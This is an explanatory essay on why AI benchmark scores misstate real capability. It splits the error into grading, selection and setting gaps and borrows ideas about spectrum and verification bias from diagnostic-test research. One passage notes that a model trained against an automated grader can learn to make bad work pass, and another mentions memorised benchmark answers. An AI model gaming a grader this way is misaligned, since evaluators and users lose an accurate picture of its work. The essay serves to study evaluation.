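# Correcting AI capability estimates for the bias toward verifiable tasks in benchmarks

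## What a benchmark score measures and what people take it to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. The model attempts each task, and an automated grader (usually a program, sometimes another model) marks the attempt right or wrong. The model's score, or pass rate, is the share of attempts marked right. Developers publish these scores when they release new models, and people outside the labs use them to judge what the models can do.

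Someone who reads that a model scored 80% on a coding benchmark usually wants to know how well it would do at programming in general, or at office work or research. But graders have to mark many attempts cheaply and consistently, so benchmarks consist mainly of verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check. Much of the work people want done can't be checked this way. Benchmark scores therefore overstate models' general ability if models are better at verifiable work than at other work, and understate it if they are worse. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not correct this bias, because it would only give a more precise estimate of ability at verifiable tasks.

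### A task that a program can grade and one that it cannot

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark with 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task began as a real issue, such as a bug report, that the project's maintainers eventually resolved. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests already passed on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If both sets pass, the model gets credit for the task without anyone having to read its code.

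Suppose a research group has the resources for one large project next year and asks a model which direction to take. No test can check the answer. The group may need years to find out whether the advice was good, and it will never find out what the rejected directions would have produced. Two experienced researchers could disagree about the answer. A benchmark builder could substitute a checkable question, such as which of two old papers went on to collect more citations, but answering that is a different task from advising the group on its next project.

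Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, uses choosing a research direction as its example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models can be tested on such work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on tasks from their own organisation, including planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. They note that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks, which is the main reason so little of this testing is done.

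### The target tasks

The target tasks are all the tasks that a claim of capability covers, so the same score can be a good guide for one reader and a poor guide for another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. That is already a modest reading of the score. A reader who takes the 60% to be about software engineering as a whole has chosen a much larger set of target tasks, including design decisions and conversations with users, and must extrapolate further from the same score.

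A score is a good estimate of success on the target tasks if the benchmark's tasks are representative of them and the grader agrees with the people who need the work. Errors can also cancel, as shown below, but not reliably. Psychologists worked out much of this for tests of people. They call the first requirement content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a related account by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats the use of a test as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. For example, a grader might mark every patch correctly while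 the benchmark contains the wrong mix of work.

### Splitting the error into parts

We can write the error down exactly. For a task drawn at random from the target tasks, let Y be 1 if the model's work truly succeeds and 0 if it does not. The usual standard for true success is the judgement of experts who would have to use the work. This standard is imperfect because experts make mistakes and disagree with each other. Let S be 1 if the task can enter the benchmark and 0 if it cannot. Let G be the automated grader's mark, which exists only for tasks with S = 1.

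The benchmark score estimates E[G|S=1], the average mark on tasks that can enter. The reader wants E[Y], the average true success on all target tasks. Since every task either can or cannot enter,

E[Y] = P(S=1)·E[Y|S=1] + P(S=0)·E[Y|S=0].

Replacing P(S=1) with 1 − P(S=0) and rearranging gives

E[Y|S=1] − E[Y] = P(S=0)·(E[Y|S=1] − E[Y|S=0]).

Adding E[G|S=1] − E[Y|S=1] to both sides produces the full identity:

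E[G|S=1] − E[Y] = (E[G|S=1] − E[Y|S=1]) + P(S=0)·(E[Y|S=1] − E[Y|S=0]).

The left side is the error a reader makes by treating the score as the success rate on the target tasks. The first bracket on the right is the **grading gap**, the difference between the grader's pass rate and the experts' acceptance rate on the same tasks. The rest is the **selection gap**, the difference between true success on benchmark tasks and true success on the target tasks. It equals the share of target tasks that cannot be included in the benchmark, multiplied by how much better the model does on tasks that can be included than on those that cannot.

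Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, but experts accept only 70% of the same work. The benchmark cannot include 60% of the target tasks, and the model succeeds on 40% of those. Its success rate across all target tasks is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, so the benchmark score is 28 points too high. Grading accounts for 10 of those points, and task selection accounts for the other 18, which is 0.6 × (70 − 40).

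The identity is arithmetic and requires no assumption about AI, but it does require the benchmark to be a representative sample of all the tasks that could enter it. Real benchmarks are narrower. SWE-bench Verified, for example, covers twelve projects, and many verifiable coding tasks come from other projects. The simplest fix is to define S = 1 as the kinds of task that are actually in the benchmark, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

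On this reading, memorisation contributes to the selection gap, because it raises true success on the benchmark's tasks relative to tasks without published answers. OpenAI compares training a model on a benchmark's published solutions to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. A memorised patch may be good, in which case the grader and the expert agree about it and the grading gap does not change.

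### What surveys have in common with benchmarks

Survey statisticians have used the selection term for decades under the name nonresponse bias. Some people in a sample never answer, so they have to describe the population using those who do. Bose (2001), in *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, gives the bias as the nonresponse rate times the expected difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The selection gap is the same product, with uncheckable tasks in place of nonrespondents.

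According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a compilation of 59 specialised studies found very little correlation between survey nonresponse rates and measures of bias. A benchmark can likewise omit most of the work and still have a small selection gap. If the model in the example succeeded on 68% of the uncheckable tasks instead of 40%, the gap would be 1.2 points, even with 60% of the work missing. If only 10% of the work were missing but the original 30-point difference remained, the gap would be 3 points. The fact that most jobs are not verifiable is therefore not enough to show that benchmarks are far off. That would also require knowing how models do on the missing work, and the benchmark has no data on that.

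Bias becomes likely when the thing being measured affects who gets into the sample. For example, the National Research Council notes that people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys about volunteering with low response rates tend to contain too many volunteers. Something similar may be happening with AI. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can recognise success. The property that lets a task into a benchmark therefore also makes it convenient to train on. Epoch AI raised this possibility after finding that AI progress had sped up on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

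### Either gap can be negative

This gives some reason to expect a positive selection gap, but the sign is not guaranteed. Benchmark builders want tasks that separate the best models from each other, so they tend to leave out what every model can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because one model, Claude Fable 5.1, could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch still needs charts. A test without them is harder than the work it stands for, and to that extent it understates what the model can do there. (People grade that set, so the example is about selection by difficulty and not by checkability, but the identity treats both in the same way.)

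Grading can also err in either direction, by being too lenient or too strict. METR found that SWE-bench Verified's grader passed more patches than maintainers said they would merge. OpenAI, which has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, audited a 27.6% subset that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. In a later discussion of coding evaluations, OpenAI said part of the problem is that a project's developers write the tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different correct solution.

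The table shows how the signs can combine. The figures are invented percentages, the gaps are in percentage points, and in every row 60% of the target tasks are outside the benchmark.

| Case | Score | True success, benchmark tasks | True success, other tasks | True success overall | Grading gap | Selection gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 80 | 70 | 40 | 52 | +10 | +18 | +28 |
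| Strict grader | 60 | 70 | 40 | 52 | −10 | +18 | +8 |
| Errors that cancel | 52 | 70 | 40 | 52 | −18 | +18 | 0 |
| Unusually hard benchmark | 35 | 30 | 65 | 51 | +5 | −21 | −16 |

The score in the third row is exactly right only because the errors from strict tests and task selection happen to cancel. Fixing the tests without correcting for selection would make the score 18 points too high.

### The setting gap

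The identity assumes that a task has the same outcome wherever the model does it. In practice, a model has users who change their minds, a history it may not know about, and limits on time and access. The **setting gap** is the difference between a model's success rate in a test and its success rate on the same kind of task in use, and it adds to the other two gaps. If the model in the worked example succeeded on 52% of the target tasks under test conditions but only 45% in use, the setting gap would be 7 points and the total error 35.

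Missing context is one reason benchmark scores can differ from a model's usefulness in real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained to be fair to both people and models, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a codebase. But real settings can also help a model by providing feedback. METR's agents in the maintainer study had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. A model that fails in a single attempt might well succeed after a colleague points out the mistake, in which case the test understates its usefulness.

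### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes in two units other than a plain pass rate.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, partly because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.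 In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. That update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that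 difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Task selection affects time horizons as much as scores, since METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear success criteria. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its main tasks. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer use. The ratio may well have changed since, but it gives an idea of how much a horizon can depend on the tasks chosen.

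The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for general capability, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

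Here C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no meaning outside that scale. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark.

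Benchmark scores are the only data that go into the index. If a grader is equally lenient to every model, comparisons suffer little, because the fit mostly treats the benchmark as easier. But if one developer trains especially hard on verifiable tasks, its models gain ECI points whether or not they have improved at anything else. Using 41 benchmarks protects against the quirks of any single one, but much less against biases they share. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that in some cases benchmarks with a common score format or task structure correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks that are meant to measure the same ability.

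## How medicine learned that test accuracy depends on who is tested

Medicine has a similar problem with diagnostic tests. Researchers try a new test on a sample of patients, compare its results with those of a more reliable method, and publish the accuracy they find. Doctors then use the test on other patients. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out how the choice of patients and the method of checking can distort the published figures, and have measured some of the distortions.

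### Sensitivity and specificity

An accuracy study compares a test with a reference standard (often called a gold standard), the best available way to find out who has the disease. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) defines the two usual measures as **sensitivity**, the probability that a patient with the disease tests positive, and **specificity**, the probability that a patient without the disease tests negative.

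The table below follows a hypothetical example from *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have one.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 28 | 828 | 856 |
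| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 72/100, or 72%, and the specificity is 828/900, or 92%. Only half of the patients who test positive have the infection (72 of 144), because uninfected patients are so much more common. Doctors generally know that the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Fewer realize that sensitivity and specificity can also change depending on which patients are tested.

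### The spectrum effect

In the same example, the doctor also finds an earlier study of the test, which compared 40 patients with bacterial infections from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With those figures, a positive result in the doctor's own practice would seem to mean a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance is 50%. The hospital study's counts were correct, but its infected and uninfected patients were easier to tell apart than the doctor's.

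Test accuracy depends on who is tested because most diseases come in degrees. A test measures something like blood sugar, with some error, and classifies the patient as ill if the measurement is above a cut-off. The error is most likely to change the result for people whose true value is close to the cut-off. A sample of clearly ill and clearly healthy people contains few of them, so the test rarely misclassifies anyone. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations, each with 20% of people ill. Sensitivity was 85% in the population with many people near the cut-off and 98% in the one where the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

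Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They reviewed studies of diagnostic tests to find out why many had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They found that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, and had let the diagnosis and the reading of the test be made in ways that could influence each other.

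Lachs and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992). They studied the urine dipstick, a quick test for urinary tract infection, in 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, the treating clinician recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Every patient then had both the dipstick and a laboratory culture, the reference standard. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, and 56% among the other 259.

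The dipstick, the culture and the clinic were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the patients. A study of typical cases would have found a sensitivity of about 92%, but a doctor who used the dipstick to rule out infection in doubtful cases would have missed 44% of the infections.

Many writers call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer **spectrum effect**, because the variation is real and each dipstick figure is right for its own group. Bias arises only when somebody applies one group's figure to another group.

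Leaving out unclear cases has a similar effect. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies with 146 patients in total, which may have excluded unclear scans, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study took 183 consecutive patients and required the person doing the scan to call it positive or negative, however unclear the image. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

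### How much study design changes the results

Researchers estimate the usual size of these errors by comparing flawed and better studies of the same tests. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) did this with 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A useless test has an odds ratio of 1, and the test in the table above has an odds ratio of (72/28)/(72/828), or about 30.

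Studies that recruited ill patients and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The figure was 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) for studies that checked positive and negative results by different methods. As a rough guide, tripling the odds ratio would make a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity look like one with 87% of each.

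A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, and its results were less clear-cut. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the most extreme design, had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but there were only five of them and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1). But studies that selected patients by referral for the test rather than by symptoms had odds ratios half as high (0.3 to 0.9). The effect of some flaws also varied a lot between diseases. So medicine has good evidence that unrepresentative samples tend to make a test look more accurate than it is, but it has no standard correction for any given study, let alone for an AI benchmark.

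### Three faults in the checking

The spectrum effect concerns which patients enter a study. Three other faults concern how researchers find out whether those patients are ill.

**Partial verification** means that only some patients get the reference standard, and the test result helps to decide which. It causes an error called verification bias. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. The reference standard was what surgeons found when they operated, so all 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operate on a child without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis. Among the children it included, the pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific, which would make it useless as a sign. Including the missing children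 would have shown that it has some value.

**Differential verification** means that everyone gets checked, but by different methods depending on the test result. In one study, researchers checked for broken elbows by asking 958 adults to straighten their arms. All 647 who couldn't had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray and the researchers followed up the other 253 to see whether problems developed. They recorded five fractures among the 311. But small fractures can heal without causing trouble, and Kohn and colleagues estimate from the X-rayed group that about six more went unnoticed, which would bring the number the test missed to about 11.

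The last fault is an **imperfect reference standard**. In a study of 212 people with bad coughs, 27 had whooping cough, but bacterial culture, the traditional standard, detected only eight of them. A genetic test detected ten of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Measured against culture, its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5%, because it detected five of the eight cases that culture had found. Both methods tended to miss the same patients, and these shared misses did not count against the genetic test. If their errors had been unrelated, the comparison would have made the genetic test look worse than it was.

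### The QUADAS-2 checklist

Reviewers who combine the results of many accuracy studies need a consistent way to look for these faults, and for years the usual one was QUADAS-2, a checklist that Wright (2015) reprints in full in *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies*. It has four parts: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", which covers who received which check and when. For each part, the reviewer answers a set of questions with yes, no or unclear and then rates the risk of bias. The table pairs the four faults with the questions that would detect them. The directions come from Kohn and colleagues.

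| Fault | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on specificity | What QUADAS-2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum effect | Too high if the ill patients are sicker than usual | Too high if the others are healthier than usual | Did the researchers enrol patients consecutively or at random? Did they avoid recruiting ill and healthy people separately? Did they avoid inappropriate exclusions? |
| Partial verification | Too high | Too low | Did all patients receive a reference standard? |
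| Differential verification | Too high if the disease can clear up unnoticed; too low if it only becomes detectable later | Same as for sensitivity | Did all patients receive the same reference standard? |
| Imperfect reference standard | Too high if both methods make the same errors; too low if their errors are unrelated | Same as for sensitivity | Is the reference standard likely to classify the condition correctly? |

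For the first three parts of QUADAS-2, reviewers also rate a study's applicability, which is whether its patients, test and condition match their own question. A study can be unbiased for its own patients and still be a poor guide to other patients, and the same is true of a benchmark and its tasks.

The faults persist despite the checklist. Reviewers rated only 39% of 308 studies of tests for blood clots as having a low risk of bias in every part, according to *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*. A revised version, *Quadas-3* (2026), replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe the ideal study for their question and then judge each accuracy estimate separately, since one study may contain both good and bad estimates.

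### Two ways to apply this to AI

There are two natural ways to apply these ideas to AI benchmarks, and they are easy to confuse because "test" means something different in each.

| In medicine | With the model as the test | With the automated grader as the test |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The AI model | The program or model that marks the work |
| The patients | Tasks | The model's attempts at benchmark tasks |
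| The reference standard | Whatever establishes that a task was done properly | Expert judgement of each attempt |
| The resulting error | Selection gap | Grading gap |

In the AI case, the model is the test, the benchmark's tasks are the patients in the study, and the target tasks are the patients in the doctor's waiting room. If the benchmark contains mostly clear-cut tasks, and the model does better on those, its score will be too high for the same reason that the hospital study's figures were. The idea of a spectrum carries over, but sensitivity and specificity don't, because tasks don't divide into ill and healthy ones. A model has a single success rate instead.

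Several AI researchers have already made this comparison or come close to it. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a benchmark of 50 medical images, lists spectrum bias among its limitations. Its creators deliberately chose difficult cases to find the limits of what models can do, so the bias probably makes models look worse than they would on a hospital's routine images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a way to combine benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that those benchmarks are far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks.

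*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmark questions the way a medical study describes its patients. Among 18,707 health questions from benchmarks, 4.6% concerned people over 65, although this group visits doctors' offices more often than any other age group. The sample is therefore unrepresentative, but the scores may still be about right if models answer questions about older people just as well.

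**With the automated grader as the test**, a positive result is a pass and the "disease" is being acceptable work. The grader's sensitivity is the share of acceptable attempts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable attempts that it fails. A strict grader has low sensitivity and a lenient one has low specificity. If θ is the share of attempts that experts would accept,

grading gap = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity).

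The first term is the share of all attempts that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. In the earlier example, a model scored 80% while experts accepted 70% of its work. A grader that passes all good work and a third of bad work would produce that 10-point gap. For a weaker model with 40% acceptable work, the same grader would produce a 20-point gap, because there is more bad work to let through. A lenient grader therefore inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

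Some graders are much worse than this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested language models as graders and found that they recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. At 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, a model whose work is acceptable 70% of the time would score about 90%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this second comparison. It gives the grader a sensitivity and a specificity, then corrects its scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, also treat the grader as an imperfect screening test. They add that when people check only some of a model's answers, choosing which ones to check based on the model's confidence creates verification bias. People who mostly check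 answers the model was unsure about will see too few of its confident mistakes.

The faults in checking carry over directly to this comparison. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, examined problems that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that reject good patches, but it is partial verification and gives little evidence of how often bad patches pass. An expert who sees the automated mark before judging the work introduces the second problem that Ransohoff and Feinstein described. The spectrum effect also applies to graders, since one that is accurate on short, conventional answers may do worse on long or unusual ones.

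### Where the comparison breaks down

If a doctor tests a patient with a dipstick and never orders a culture, the patient still has a dipstick result and either has an infection or doesn't. Statisticians can often estimate whether the patient has one from similar patients who did have a culture. The standard correction for partial verification, by Begg and Greenes, works this way.

Usually nobody has run the model on an uncheckable task, and often there is no agreed right answer to check a result against. No laboratory could determine which project a research group should choose next, for example. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that in many applications a language model's output is not simply correct or incorrect. The medical comparison works well for Choi and colleagues because they study multiple-choice questions, where every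 answer is right or wrong whether or not a person has checked it. It is much weaker for tasks like choosing a research project.

This also limits medicine's best remedy, which is to test consecutive patients. Lachs and colleagues enrolled every adult who came in for a urine test, and the laboratory could culture every sample. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends testing medical AI on consecutive cases for the same reason. An evaluator could sample office work this way too, for instance by taking the next hundred tasks that someone is given. That would correct the sampling, but many of those tasks would have no equivalent of the culture, so the evaluator would have to rely on experts' opinions.

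The other important difference is that developers can train a model on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, whereas a dipstick reacts to the same chemicals whichever patients are in the study. Reiter (2025) complains in *benchmarks distract us from what matters* that developers optimise models for mathematics and science benchmarks that few users care about. Medicine has a mild version of this problem, since researchers can tune a test to the patients they developed it on, and Usher-Smith and colleagues advise evaluating it on a separate group. For AI, testing on new tasks of the same kind is only a partial remedy, because it can show that a model has memorised answers but not that it has become unusually good at checkable tasks in general.

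Training also complicates the second comparison. A model rewarded by an automated grader can learn to produce work that passes even when it is bad, whereas patients don't learn to produce a particular dipstick result. The grader's specificity can then fall from one model to the next without any change to the grader, so an evaluator who measured it on last year's model would need to measure it again.

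## How the need for a checkable answer decides which tasks get in

Much real work is expensive to check, so benchmark builders can't just sample work as it arrives. They choose tasks with checkable results or rewrite tasks until a program can check them, and both methods leave out some of the original work.

### How a task changes on its way into a benchmark

Suppose a user complains to the maintainers of a data-analysis program that it is slow. One maintainer asks what the user was trying to do, remembers a similar complaint from last year, and discusses with colleagues whether a fix is worth delaying a new feature. The maintainer might then speed up the program, or just tell the user a quicker way to get the same result.

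Real requests are often vague. A user might say only, "The program is slow." To turn that into a benchmark task with a checkable answer, the builder has to specify which operation to speed up and by how much, so the model no longer has to find out what the user needs. OpenAI gave underspecified issue descriptions as one reason for screening the original SWE-bench tasks, which led to SWE-bench Verified.

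The model also has to be able to do the task without background knowledge or help from other people. Background knowledge can save a lot of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave outside contractors issues from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Some benchmarks provide a little of this knowledge or help. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), for example, the model can get information from simulated colleagues.

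A benchmark task needs a single right answer or a test. For a task about speeding up a program, the benchmark builder therefore drops the option of advising the user and asks only for a faster program that produces the same output. The new code's maintainability won't affect the score unless somebody finds a way to measure it.

Benchmark builders also want people who try or review a task to agree on the answer. METR wrote 71 very short tasks and dropped the five that more than one of its human testers failed. Some were probably badly written, but a rule like this also removes questions that competent people disagree on, such as whether extra speed is worth extra complexity.

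Finally, grading has to be quick, because evaluators do a lot of it. METR runs each model six times on every task, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. If an expert needed an hour to judge each run, grading one model would take 25 working weeks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 earlier benchmarks, nine of which use automated graders. The two that rely on people, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, have only about 200 to 250 tasks each.

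By this point the maintainer's job looks much like a task METR uses, which is to speed up a language model training script as much as possible without changing its behaviour. This is hard and useful engineering, and METR allows people eight hours for it. But the job no longer involves finding out what the user wanted or deciding whether to do the work.

Many benchmark builders skip the rewriting and take tasks that already have checkable answers. *Measuring what Matters*, which reviewed 445 benchmarks, found that builders often took tasks from existing sources without making sure the tasks were representative. Exams are one such source, and examiners had already chosen those questions partly because they were easy to mark.

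### What METR's tasks leave out

METR lists five systematic differences between its own tasks and real ones.

| Feature of METR's tasks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A program scores every task | Open-ended solutions and the need for sensible value judgements |
| The model doesn't deal with other agents | Coordinating, competing and predicting what others will do |
| Resources are rarely scarce | Making efficient use of something limited |
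| Single mistakes are rarely costly | Work that one error can ruin |
| The environment rarely changes unless the model acts on it | Reacting to events |

Only the first difference follows directly from automated grading, but the need to repeat a test many times probably contributes to others. If a human colleague takes part, or the environment changes by itself, two models may not face the same task. METR says its tasks allow for mistakes partly because of cost. It pays people to do the tasks so that it can time them, and those timings would be more expensive to collect if the tasks allowed less room for error.

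To see how much the differences matter, METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the rest. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. One reader replied that the graph still contains useful information and that critics should predict where it will fail to generalise. Both points seem fair, since messiness clearly matters for claims about what models can do now but matters little for claims about how fast they are improving. A more basic limitation is that even the messiest tasks had automated graders, so the comparison can't show how models do on work that no program can grade.

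### Which jobs and skills benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in steps, for example by using a web browser. For the comparison, the researchers built two classifications of work from O*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in 1,016 occupations. One classifies work by field, with 23 job families at the top level, and the other by skill, with 41 skills at the most detailed level.

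The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them near-repeats. The researchers sampled each benchmark in small batches until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. They then gave each task's instructions to GPT-5 and asked which fields and skills the task involved. Two people checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills. These are shares of categories, not of employment, and one task is enough to cover a category. The tasks are distributed much more unevenly. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment, but The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* lists 8,622 benchmark tasks for them, using figures from the study's charts. That is about 45% of the study's total of 19,179, in which a task can count towards several fields. Wang and colleagues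 estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management has 1.4% of the tasks and legal work has 0.3%.

The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers", dominate them. When the researchers weighted employment by each skill's importance to each job, these two made up only 3.1% and 2.4% of the total. The benchmarks rarely test skills that involve interacting with other people, although most jobs need them. According to The Decoder, no task involved guiding and motivating subordinates or developing teams.

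Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to builders favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. That would explain why so much management and legal work is missing even though people do it on computers. But the study didn't measure how checkable each field is, and the pattern could also have other causes. *TheAgentCompany*, for instance, mentions tasks biased towards what matters to computer-science academics. The coverage figures also can't give the size of the selection gap, just as a survey's response rate can't give its bias. They are more useful as a source of weights for adjusting scores.

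### Wider coverage doesn't remove the filter

*Agents' Last Exam* is an attempt to fix the coverage problem. More than 250 experts from different industries helped build it, mostly by contributing projects they had already completed. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of work, from manufacturing to animation. By its builders' own count, 16 major earlier benchmarks together left out 13 of those fields.

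The list of fields had already been filtered, however. Sun and colleagues began with the O*NET occupations and kept those whose work people can do at a computer, needs expertise, and produces results that someone can evaluate objectively. This left 117 occupation codes, out of 867 detailed occupations in the US classification, which they grouped into fields, adding a few newer kinds of work. Many of the missing occupations are physical jobs, and the paper doesn't report how many others failed because their results were too hard to evaluate. Still, covering all 55 fields means covering less than all computer work.

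The builders filter again when they choose tasks within each field. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nobody could check the result objectively. They suggest reproducing an existing role-playing game instead, so that a program can compare the two versions' maps, characters and events. Other creative tasks in the benchmark also involve reproducing existing material. In one, the model must turn a recording of an orchestral piece into a score, and in another it must make an animated character copy the movements in a video. These tasks require skill with professional software, but they don't test whether the model can decide what the music or movement should be, as composers and animators also have to do.

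The builders send a proposed task back for redesign if the only way to score it is to ask a language model whether the result looks right. Some visual tasks use a model as the grader, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. So the benchmark can list animation among its fields and still provide little evidence of whether a model can design an animation.

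Evaluators can include tasks without checkable answers by paying people to judge the work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using places where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and short-story contests. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges already marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

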